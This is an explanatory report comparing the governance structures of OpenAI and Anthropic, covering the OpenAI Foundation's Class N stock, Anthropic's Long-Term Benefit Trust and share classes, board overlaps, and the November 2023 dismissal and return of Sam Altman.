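# Comparing corporate governance and safety practice at OpenAI, Anthropic and smaller AI safety companies

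## What the structures are and what they are supposed to do

Corporate governance is the rules that determine who runs a company, whose interests they must serve and who can replace them. Some companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) and describe safety as part of their purpose have departed from the usual rules. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a nonprofit foundation above its business. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, lets trustees with no financial stake in the company elect part of its board. The founders of both companies expected commercial pressure to conflict with safety, and they wanted somebody inside the company to be able to resist it.

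### Boards, duties and kinds of company

A corporation's board of directors chooses the chief executive, who hires and manages everyone else. It also approves the largest decisions, such as a sale of the company. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for a defined beneficiary or purpose. Types of company differ in who elects the directors, whom or what the duty serves, and where the profit goes.

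In an ordinary company, the stockholders elect the directors, can remove them and can sue them for breach of duty. Many companies also pay directors partly in stock. When Anthropic explained its own structure in 2023, it observed that all these mechanisms push directors towards the stockholders' financial interests. However, under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. Even an ordinary board can therefore often defend a cautious choice in court, though stockholders who dislike the choice can still vote the directors out.

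The most influential stockholders in a start-up are usually venture capital firms. According to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), these investors normally buy preferred shares, which carry extra rights, and take seats on the board. They often hold most of the votes as well, and they use this position to influence the hiring and firing of senior managers, the budget and any sale of the company.

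A nonprofit corporation has no stockholders. Its directors owe their duty to the organisation's charitable purpose and may not take a share of its earnings. In most cases, only a fellow director or the state's attorney general can sue them for neglecting that purpose. A nonprofit cannot sell shares, which makes it hard to raise large sums, but it can own a business that sells them.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) sells shares and seeks profit, but its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Delaware, the legal home of most large American public companies, created the form in 2013, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* The eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade both use it. PBC status does not by itself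 change who elects the directors, so stockholders can still replace a board that they think gives too much weight to the public interest.

From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI's contracts with investors included a "capped profit" arrangement. It limited investors' returns to a set multiple of their investment, and any excess went to the nonprofit.

A company can separate votes from ownership by issuing some shares that carry profit and few votes, and others that carry votes and no profit. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes five share classes at Anthropic, including a Class F share that gives the co-founders 50.1% of general votes and a Class T share through which the trustees elect directors. Neither has any economic rights. Votes and ownership are also separate at OpenAI. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, reports that the OpenAI nonprofit appoints every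 director of the business, a power that does not shrink with its shareholding. He seems to treat ownership as control when he writes that the nonprofit gave up nearly three-quarters of its control when its stake became 26%.

Companies combine these forms. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab and added the capped-profit business in 2019 to pay for its models. On 28 October 2025 it completed a restructuring that removed the cap and turned the business into a PBC, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received equity worth about $130 billion, according to *Built to benefit everyone* by the company's chair, Taylor (2025). Anthropic began in 2021, when a group of researchers left OpenAI because they feared it was not on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).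 In 2023 Anthropic, already a PBC, released Claude and set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), whose trustees elect part of its board. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after a share sale and private placement that raised more than $107 billion in total. OpenAI has not listed, but Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that it is considering a listing in 2027.

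### The claim behind the structures

The argument for an unusual structure starts from externalities, the costs or benefits of a transaction to people who took no part in it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but the general public has no contract with it and so cannot charge it for a risk. Anthropic argues that ordinary governance serves the public less well as externalities grow, and that AI may produce larger ones than any earlier technology while the law lags behind.

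Competition makes the problem worse. A company that spends two more months testing a model bears the whole cost of the delay, in lost sales and perhaps in customers who move to a rival. If the testing prevents an accident, most of the benefit goes to people outside the company. An investor who would hate to see an accident may still press for an earlier release, because the lost revenue is certain and shows up in the accounts.

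*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, gives a more exact version of this story, taken from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. They imagine a public company that behaves well at some cost to profit. A bidder offers to buy the shares at a premium, planning to drop the good behaviour and earn more. Each small stockholder knows that a single holding will not decide the outcome, feels little responsibility for it, and sells, even if most of them would have preferred the company to stay as it was. Directors who want to keep control anticipate this and drop the good behaviour themselves. Hart and Zingales call the result amoral drift, and say it occurs even without a bidder if directors believe the law obliges them to maximise stockholder value. Their remedies include binding charter provisions, shares with unequal votes and an entrenched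 board like that of a charitable foundation. OpenAI and Anthropic have each adopted measures close to these.

There are three points at which such a structure can weaken the pressure:

- **Control.** People who gain nothing from an early release choose the directors, so directors need not fear for their seats when they delay one.
- **Duty.** The law or the charter allows or obliges directors to weigh public harm, so a stockholder cannot easily win a lawsuit over the lost profit.
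- **Money.** A limit on returns reduces what investors can gain by hurrying.

Any one of these may achieve little without the others. Directors with a broad duty but no protected seats can lose their posts for acting on it, and even directors with protected seats need the next round of funding if the company spends more than it earns.

Anthropic says that its Long-Term Benefit Trust can give leaders a reason to examine future models for catastrophic risk "rather than prioritizing being the first to market above all other objectives". The company expects no conflict between public benefit and profit in most daily decisions, and designed the Trust for rare, extreme decisions. It calls the arrangement an experiment, and *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust (2023)*, written by the lawyers who drew up the Trust, describes "a kind of modest experiment".

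OpenAI has changed both its stated aim and its approach to profit. Ebrahim found that the nonprofit's tax filing for 2022 described its aim as AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". At that time the company's website advised investors to regard their money "in the spirit of a donation". The current mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Taylor calls the 2025 arrangement "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry", and argues that mission and commercial success will advance together because a more valuable company makes the Foundation richer. The original design treated the need for profit as a danger and tried to shut it out, whereas the present one gives the overseer a large financial interest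 in the business and relies on control and duty for the protection that the cap was once supposed to help provide.

Evidence from other industries gives the idea some support. Foundations own or control many companies in Europe, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites research that finds such companies fairly successful financially and better able than others to resist short-term profit motives. The same research suggests that some separation between foundation directors and company managers helps keep the profit motive from taking over the management. The findings apply only loosely to AI, because these companies did not have to raise tens of billions of dollars in a race with rivals.

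### The sceptics' answer

Sceptics reply that investors and staff decide in the end, whatever the charter provides. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic took power away from stockholders, then gave large stakes in future profit to employees and to the technology companies that supply them with computing power. It calls these groups "superstakeholders". An AI company cannot easily replace its researchers or its computing supplier, so a threat by either to leave can outweigh a formal majority on the board, even if the group making it has no votes.

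The chapter's main example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days, after nearly all the staff threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier. The board had full formal authority to dismiss him. The episode is strong evidence that staff and suppliers can defeat a board, but weaker evidence that they were motivated by profit. In a letter that Fan and Nguyen quote at length, the employees accused the directors of incompetence and of undermining the company's mission. Employees who held valuable equity also had a financial reason to sign, and outsiders cannot separate the two motives.

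Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School object on other grounds. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), they point out that both companies raise billions from profit-seeking investors and then let self-appointed individuals override those investors. They fear that these individuals will hurt both the investors and the mission. They cite the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors could overrule its parent company, Unilever, on its social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the firm's Israeli licensee. After boycotts, lawsuits and a fall in its share price, Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell in Israel and the territories it controls, the outcome the directors had set out to prevent.

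Fried reads OpenAI's 2023 crisis the same way. He told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that the directors had tried to increase safety but ended up with Altman still in charge and the safety-minded directors and researchers gone. He thinks Anthropic's design is more workable because a large enough majority of investors can abolish the Trust, which keeps the trustees moderate. Supporters of the structures might see this power as a concession to the sceptics, since it gives investors the final say.

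Some critics doubt that any company structure could be enough. In *Avoiding AI catastrophe is 'beyond corporate governance'*, Hinks (2023) reports a Harvard specialist's view that catastrophic risk from AI calls for public regulation. Someone who holds this view could still think that company structures help at the margin.

### Smaller AI safety companies

OpenAI and Anthropic are unusual in both size and form, and a structure that fails under their capital needs might work in a company that needs less money. "Smaller AI safety companies" here means developers that train their own models and state a safety mission, firms that sell evaluation or interpretability services, and nonprofit research groups. Evaluation is testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and interpretability is studying its internal workings to learn why it acts as it does. The Alignment Research Center, whose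 founder Paul Christiano was one of Anthropic's first trustees, is one of the nonprofit research groups.

Smaller AI safety companies face different pressures depending on their business. A developer is under the same pressure to release early as its larger rivals. An evaluation firm has no frontier model to release, but it may depend for income on the companies whose models it tests, and its hard decision is whether to report a finding that is unwelcome to a client. A company with a safety mission does not necessarily have a special governance structure. According to Gioino, Fried and Reiter note that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati both left OpenAI and founded companies without mission guardians.

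### Seven questions, and what counts as an answer

The same seven questions apply to every company, large or small:

1. Who appoints and removes the directors?
2. Has that control held in a dispute?
3. What must the directors weigh, and who can enforce it?
4. Who profits from the company's success, including staff and suppliers who hold equity?
5. Who can stop the release of a model?
6. What has the company in fact stopped or delayed?
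7. What can outsiders verify?

CNA notes that no law requires an independent audit of whether a public benefit corporation pursues its stated benefit. As a result, much of what the public knows about these companies comes from the companies themselves.

Answers also vary in strength. The weakest useful answer is that a charter, contract or agreement gives somebody the right to act. For example, readers can confirm from the October 2025 agreements that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, has the authority to halt a release, but this does not show that the committee would use it.

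A power that has been used is better evidence than an unused one, because it shows that the holder knows about the power and can exercise it. The Foundation, for example, has used its right to appoint the directors of OpenAI Group. All but one of the directors sit on both boards, according to Ebrahim. The appointments therefore added few new overseers, and there is no sign that they hurt the business.

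The strongest evidence that a governance structure works is the use of its powers against the company's commercial interest. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, says of Anthropic in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that "the real test emerges if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". OpenAI's board used its power in this way when it dismissed Altman, which put at risk a company then worth more than $80 billion, but it failed to make the decision last a week.

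Delays are harder to classify. In late September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of its latest model amid security concerns, CNA reported. An ordinary company might have done the same for fear of lawsuits or damage to its reputation. To credit the governance structure, one would need to know who made the decision, what the company gave up, and whether managers would have released the model if they had been free to.

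A power that overseers never use may still matter, because managers who expect a refusal may never ask for permission. The formal record would then be empty, as it would be if the overseers never questioned anything. Only evidence from inside the company, such as board minutes or participants' testimony, could show which had happened.

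## Who can appoint and remove the directors

Outsiders can mostly work out who can appoint and remove a company's directors without inside evidence, because companies put these powers in writing. For any company, the first step is to list the board seats and find who can appoint and remove the director in each one. The next is to find who can change those rules, since a right to appoint directors means little if somebody else can abolish it.

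The power to appoint directors and the power to remove them need to be considered separately. A director whom nobody can remove before her term ends can go against the wishes of the people who appointed her. If a second group can remove her, she also has to keep that group reasonably content, even though it didn't choose her. News reports often conflate the two powers, so it helps to check the company's charter (called a certificate of incorporation in Delaware) and any agreement with a regulator. A company that lists its shares also publishes a prospectus, which describes the voting rights of each class of stock.

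### OpenAI: the Foundation's Class N stock

The OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI Group through Class N common stock, which only the Foundation holds. Under a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint these directors for as long as the Foundation holds the stock. The memorandum is dated 27 October 2025, the day before OpenAI completed its restructuring. Delaware's attorney general obtained similar terms in a separate statement.

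OpenAI's original plan, from December 2024, would have given the nonprofit much less power, only that of a minority stockholder, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), an analysis by a former OpenAI employee and members of two advocacy groups. They had campaigned against the restructuring and still consider it contrary to the charity's mission, but they call the final terms a substantial improvement on that plan. They also point out that the nonprofit had more power before 2025, when it controlled the management of the business as well as the membership of its board.

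A right to appoint directors needs protection against later changes. While the Foundation holds its Class N stock, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval before it can:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- change the article of its charter that states the mission;
- sell the company or a material part of its assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- issue or create other shares that can vote in the election of directors;
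- change its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of the Class N stock.

The last three items protect the appointment power directly. Without them, the company could issue Class N stock to a friendly investor, create a rival class of voting shares, or rewrite the Foundation's rights. As an exception to the restriction on voting shares, the company may issue Class B stock without approval to pay for an acquisition.

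These approvals protect the Foundation against the company and its investors, but the Foundation's own board can consent to any of the six changes. The memorandum also leaves that board free to give up the Class N stock altogether. The outside check is a duty to notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission, a reduction of its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Surrendering the stock is not listed by name, though it would presumably count as a change of control.

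The attorney general receives notice, can demand the material facts and can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but has no veto under the memorandum. An attorney general who objected would have to persuade the Foundation or go to court, perhaps arguing that its directors had breached their duty to the charity.

A stock market listing would test these protections, because companies often rearrange their share classes before they list. Not For Private Gain (2026) found no amendments to OpenAI Group's charter up to September 2026, and asked the company to confirm that the Class N powers would survive a listing. Under the memorandum, the Foundation cannot lose those powers in a listing without its written approval. The practical risk is that the Foundation's directors might agree to give them up, especially if investors made this a condition of the sale.

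### Why "sole" applies only to appointment

The memorandum says the Foundation's board has "the power and authority" to remove the company's directors, but here it drops the word "sole". This wording fits OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain, citing the relevant article, explains that stockholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote, though stockholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than one-third of the board in any twelve months.

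Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the Foundation as having the sole power to appoint and remove directors. OpenAI's web page *Our structure* says the Foundation "can replace directors at any time". That is correct, but a reader could easily and wrongly conclude that nobody else can remove them.

The stockholders' power to remove directors looks modest. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the equity, Microsoft roughly 27%, and other investors and current and former employees the remaining 47%. If every share voted, the other stockholders could together remove a director the Foundation wanted to keep, because their 74% is more than the two-thirds they need. The Foundation could block the removal if Microsoft, or any group holding another 7.5% or so, sided with it. New share sales can dilute the Foundation's stake and make it harder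 to block a removal.

If stockholders vote to remove a director, the Foundation, not the stockholders, chooses the replacement. The company's board has nine directors, and stockholders could remove only three in twelve months. Removing a majority would therefore take a second round of removals, more than a year after the first began. By then, the Foundation would have appointed successors to the first three. The Foundation can also act much faster, since it needs only a vote of its own board.

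Investors can nevertheless use the power against an individual director. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that they would target one they considered too attached to the mission. A director who expects this might moderate her position even if nobody calls a vote. The effect is probably small while the Foundation and Microsoft hold large stakes, but it is an exception to the statement that the Foundation controls the board.

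### The overlap between OpenAI's two boards

The Foundation's control depends on who sits on its own board. In mid-2026, OpenAI listed eight directors: Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman (chief executive). David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July. In September the Foundation added Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.

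If nobody has left, the Foundation has eleven directors, and nine of them also sit on OpenAI Group's board. The other two are Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), and Christiano, who joined that committee. Both are nonvoting observers on OpenAI Group's board.

OpenAI says the overlap is meant to avoid "fragmented governance" and help the mission and commercial success advance together. This reasoning has some merit, because a wholly separate Foundation board would learn about the business second-hand and might not find out about a problem until managers chose to mention it. Two boards that disagreed could also give managers contradictory instructions.

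But the power to remove directors is a useful check only if the people who hold it can judge what the directors have done. At OpenAI, most of them would be judging their own votes. Suppose the nine company directors approve a risky decision by five votes to four, and the four dissenters then ask the Foundation's board to replace some of the majority. If a simple majority decides and everyone votes as before, the dissenters need both of the board's other members, Kolter and Christiano, to win by six votes to five. If the company vote were six to three, the dissenters would have at most five of the eleven votes and would lose.

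Before Christiano joined, the position was worse. The Foundation had ten directors after the July appointments, and Kolter was the only one without a seat on the company's board. Even after a five-to-four vote, the dissenters could have achieved no more than a tie. His arrival therefore made it possible for the Foundation to overrule a narrowly divided company board, though not a united one. (The SSC has powers of its own over safety matters, which do not depend on replacing anybody.)

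Directors might vote differently in their two roles. On the Foundation's board their duty is to the mission and the public, but on the company's board they must also consider stockholders in many decisions. *Not For Private Gain* doubts that even informed and conscientious directors could consistently keep the two roles apart. The memorandum requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on the subject, which the company's chief compliance officer gives with outside lawyers.

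If most of the directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's rights instead protect the sitting directors from large stockholders such as Microsoft, because no investor can install a rival board. *Not For Private Gain* cites a February 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off an unsolicited takeover bid. The same share class can serve the mission or entrench the incumbents, and one cannot tell from the charter alone which it is doing. *Transformer* took the harsher view that the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman, although an earlier board dismissed him in November 2023 before he returned a few days later.

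The restructuring agreements require a majority of the company's directors to be independent. Independent directors may not be employees or managers, and must have no relationship that could compromise their judgement, but the company's board decides who meets this test. Altman is the only director who works for the company, so OpenAI meets the requirement if the test is read narrowly. Not For Private Gain objects that Vélez and Vince both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, and that most of the other directors have business ties to OpenAI or interests in its industry. A customer's chief executive would have reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI, though he would not necessarily favour early releases.

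### Christiano's appointment

Christiano, a former trustee of Anthropic's Trust, has publicly criticised the industry he now helps to oversee. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He later advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as the Italian news article *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026) reports.

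Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control to an acceptable level. He was most concerned that automating AI research could let AI systems improve their successors very quickly. OpenAI had predicted that fully automating this research might be technically possible within 18 months, while Christiano's own estimate ranged from several months to several years. He added that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify.

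His appointment is some evidence that the Foundation takes its oversight role seriously, because a Foundation that wanted only agreeable directors would be unlikely to have picked him. It is weaker evidence about who controls the business, since he has one of eleven votes on the Foundation's board and none on the company's.

It is also slightly unclear whether Christiano's appointment satisfies the restructuring agreements. They required at least one "current" Foundation director, besides the chair of the SSC, to serve only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026, a year after the restructuring. OpenAI said a second director would "transition" to that role. Both words suggest that someone already on both boards would give up their seat on the company's board, but Christiano was a new director. His appointment produces the required number of Foundation-only directors, and the attorneys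 general may well consider that enough. However, it enlarges the Foundation's board and still leaves nine people on both boards.

### Anthropic: how the Trust reached a majority

Anthropic gave the job of choosing directors to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no other business to run. The Trust is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, so its trustees serve a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. In the 2023 design, which its lawyers set out in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, five trustees hold Class T stock and use it to elect directors. At first they could elect one of the five directors. This would rise to two and then three, a majority, as time passed or the company reached certain fundraising milestones.

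Anthropic picked the first trustees. Sitting trustees can now choose their successors, but they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive, who have no vote. Trustees serve one-year terms, so each regularly depends on the others' good opinion to remain in the role. The trustees are much more separate from Anthropic's directors than OpenAI's two boards are from each other, because the trustees do not spend their time running the company's affairs.

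The Trust was slow to use its rights in full. According to Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025), it appointed Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in May 2025, and its chair, Buddy Shah, cited Hastings's leadership experience and philanthropic work. Directors chosen by the Trust became a majority only after a further appointment in 2026, so for more than two years after the Trust's creation, other people had chosen most of the board. Anthropic's decisions in that period are poor evidence of how a board with a Trust majority behaves, and the period since is short.

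The choice of trustees matters as much as their formal power. Anthropic has announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Shah's background is in global health. Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the company's prospectus in detail for his newsletter thezvi, concludes that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees with these backgrounds may be well placed to recognise a reckless chief executive or a conflict of interest. They may find it harder to tell when a director is wrong about a technical risk, and would have to rely on advice.

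### Five share classes and seven seats

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 brought the first full public account of its voting rules. The company had filed a registration statement, known as an S-1, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It described the model as a new structure with no direct precedent among public companies, as UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reported. There are five classes of stock. (Anthropic's Class N has nothing to do with OpenAI's.)

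| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | One per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On limited matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC, on behalf of the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Strategic partners, including Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
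| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

Class F is a single share that the co-founders hold through Founder LLC, a company in which each continuing founder has one vote. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a majority of the seven founders decides how to vote the share, so four of them can direct 50.1% of the general vote. Anthropic can issue any number of new Class A shares without diluting that percentage.

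The founders also own ordinary shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each holds more than 240 million Class A shares, a figure that includes some stock options. The votes from those shares are part of the 49.9% held by all Class A shareholders. When the founders agree with one another, they therefore control somewhat more than 50.1% of the votes, and outside investors control somewhat less than 49.9%.

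Class F votes count in the election of three of the board's seven directors, so in practice the founders choose those three. The Trust elects the other four and can remove them. Neither the founders nor the public can vote on those four seats in an ordinary election. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives only the total of four out of seven.

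The Trust can fill three of its four seats freely, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to fill the fourth, which thezvi calls "trickier" than the others. It is safer to think of the board as three directors chosen by the Trust, three chosen in effect by the founders, and a seventh whom the Trust proposes and the committee accepts.

This makes the membership of the nominating committee important. Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power, and it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. She is the company's president, a co-founder and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Trust's majority therefore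 lets an executive help decide on the seat that gives the Trust that majority. How much her vote matters depends on who else is on the committee and how they see their role.

OpenAI's memorandum with California sets a stricter rule, requiring a nominating committee made up solely of independent directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain could find no public confirmation that the committee existed.

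### An example: three votes against three

Suppose Anthropic's board is deciding whether to release a new model that tests suggest could help criminals break into hospital networks. Managers want to release it with safeguards they consider adequate. The three directors the founders elected agree with them, but the three the Trust chose freely want another two months of work, so the seventh director has the deciding vote.

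If she votes for delay, the managers lose by four votes to three. Founder LLC cannot remove her or the other three directors in the majority, because it has no vote on the Trust's seats. The founders can try to change someone's mind or change the rules, which would take longer. If the chief executive released the model anyway, the same four directors could replace him. The trustees can elect and remove directors but cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit.

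If she votes for release, the Trust loses four to three. The trustees can remove her, but they need the nominating committee's consent to appoint a successor. The committee could keep rejecting candidates, which would leave the board tied.

A tied motion fails, so a tie would stop the release if managers need the board's approval, but would let it through if they may go ahead unless the board forbids it. The trustees can turn a losing vote into a tie, but whether that helps them depends on the rules about releases, which are separate from the rules about board seats.

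The trustees would also have little time to learn of the vote, meet and remove the director before the model was released. In a dispute that lasts days, who already holds the seventh seat matters far more than the trustees' power to replace her.

The consent rule probably has its main effect long before any such vote, when the seventh director is chosen. A committee that includes an executive is unlikely to accept a known opponent of management, and the Trust is unlikely to propose a known ally of management, so both would tend to look for somebody the other could tolerate. Anthropic may have intended this director to be a neutral tie-breaker, but the rule makes the Trust's majority less secure than "four of seven" suggests.

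### Can stockholders override the Trust?

The 2023 design contained three ways to amend the Trust or its rights. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one without the stockholders, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board, so this route is presumably now closed. Finally, a large enough majority of stockholders could act alone. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* calls this last route "a kind of failsafe" that protected stockholders against the trustees. The required majority would grow over time, as the technology became more powerful and the company gained experience with the Trust.

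Under the listing terms, the Trust now elects four of the seven directors, subject to the condition on one of them, rather than having only a promise of future seats. Its rights do not shrink when Anthropic issues new stock. These terms partly answer sceptics who have argued from the failsafe and the slow appointments that the Trust is powerless. According to UA.News, Anthropic warned investors that the structure would make it harder to remove directors by a stockholder vote, and that the interests of the Trust and the founders might differ from theirs. An activist fund that bought a large block of Class A shares and wanted faster releases could not vote out any of the Trust's directors.

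The objection is stronger in the case of the founders. In thezvi's interpretation, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The employees' influence comes from Class E shares, which carry votes on special matters and are allocated almost entirely according to how many shares each employee has pledged to charity.

This seems to shift the failsafe from outside investors to the founders. Fried expected the trustees to stay moderate because investors could abolish the Trust. But if the founders' 50.1% counts in such a vote, outside investors cannot assemble a large majority without them. At least four founders would presumably have to support an override, and they would still need enough votes from employees or other stockholders, possibly including public investors, to reach the threshold.

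Depending on how employees vote, this could constrain the founders seriously or hardly at all. Those who have pledged the most stock have the most Class E votes. Some may have joined because of Anthropic's safety mission, and they might refuse to help the founders remove an independent check. But nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman in November 2023, and employees may trust their company's leaders more than trustees they have rarely met.

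The Trust is well protected against outside investors, and it can resist the founders if they are divided or if the employees will not follow them, so "powerless" is too strong. Its position is weakest when founders and employees both think the trustees are wrong. It could then probably delay them but not prevail. This is a fairly strong arrangement for people who worry mainly about pressure from Wall Street, but it offers much less to those who worry that the founders themselves will misjudge a risk.

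### When the founders leave

Anthropic also planned for its founders' departure. Once most of them have left, the Class F share ends, and thezvi notes that the Class E shares expire with it. Class A stockholders would then elect directors to the three seats outside the Trust's control, with one vote per share. The Trust would have the most power over the board, and thezvi expects it to effectively run the company from then on.

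The directors would also serve staggered three-year terms in three groups of similar size, so only two or three of the seven seats would come up for election each year. KSL compares this to the staggered terms of the US Senate. Companies once widely used staggered terms to defend against hostile takeovers, but most large American companies now elect every director annually, which makes boards more responsive to stockholders. At Anthropic, a new investor with a majority of the Class A votes would probably need more than one annual meeting to win all three open seats, and would still face four directors the Trust had chosen.

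The failsafe might become more dangerous to the Trust at that stage. With the Class F and Class E votes gone, the large majority needed for an override would have to come from ordinary stockholders, assuming the rule survives in its present form. Pension funds, technology companies and individual investors would find it hard to agree on an override, but they could attempt one without the founders' permission, which they seemingly cannot do now.

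The prospectus covers the possibility that someone with no commitment to the mission acquires the Class T stock. Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, but the new holder would choose a majority of the directors, who interpret those provisions.

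## Whether formal control holds in a dispute

A board may have the legal right to dismiss a chief executive and still be unable to make the dismissal last. Employees can resign, investors can refuse to put in more money, and a supplier of computing power can offer it to somebody else, all without breaking any rule. To judge whether formal control held in a dispute, it helps to find out what the board could lawfully do, what its opponents could withhold, and who gave way. It can be hard to tell who gave way, because most disputes end in a settlement and some concessions last only a few months.

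The best-documented case is OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023. Much of the detail came out at the 2026 trial of *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission.

### Five days in November 2023

At the time, a single nonprofit board governed all of OpenAI. Altman, company president Greg Brockman (who chaired the board) and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever were three of its six members. The other three members were independent directors Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who held no equity in OpenAI.

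Sutskever had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. In sworn testimony from October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), he said the move became feasible only once several directors had left and most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He then sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

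*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that on 16 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. OpenAI (2023) announced the change the next day. It said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it harder for the board to do its job, but it gave no examples. The directors also removed Brockman as chair but meant him to stay as an executive. He quit the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported three more departures, including the director of research's.

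By Saturday 18 November, investors and employees were pressing the board to bring Altman back, and some reports said the board wanted to. The directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever remembered a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei about it. He was very unhappy with the idea. The other directors were more receptive, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks soon ended.

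On Sunday the board decided against Altman's return and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch. Even Shear threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to the newsletter article *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

Microsoft announced on Monday that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory there. The same day, most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated both men and then resigned. The signatories said Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee who wanted one. Fan and Nguyen cite an early count of nearly 670 signatories out of 700 employees, or about 96%. Field gives a later figure of more than 750, so the workforce must have been larger than 700. The exact share is uncertain, but very few people refused to sign. Murati signed first, and Sutskever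 also signed, days after voting for the dismissal.

The employees also had money at stake that week. Investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and The Information reported that the dismissal had put the sale at risk. It went ahead after Altman returned. An employee who expects cash within weeks has more reason to fear a long dispute than one whose shares may be worth something in ten years. However, Sutskever, who owned equity himself, testified that he had not worried about losing it.

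### What each side got from the settlement

OpenAI announced an agreement late on 21 November. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, Bret Taylor joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a member. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board, according to a message from Altman to employees that OpenAI published.

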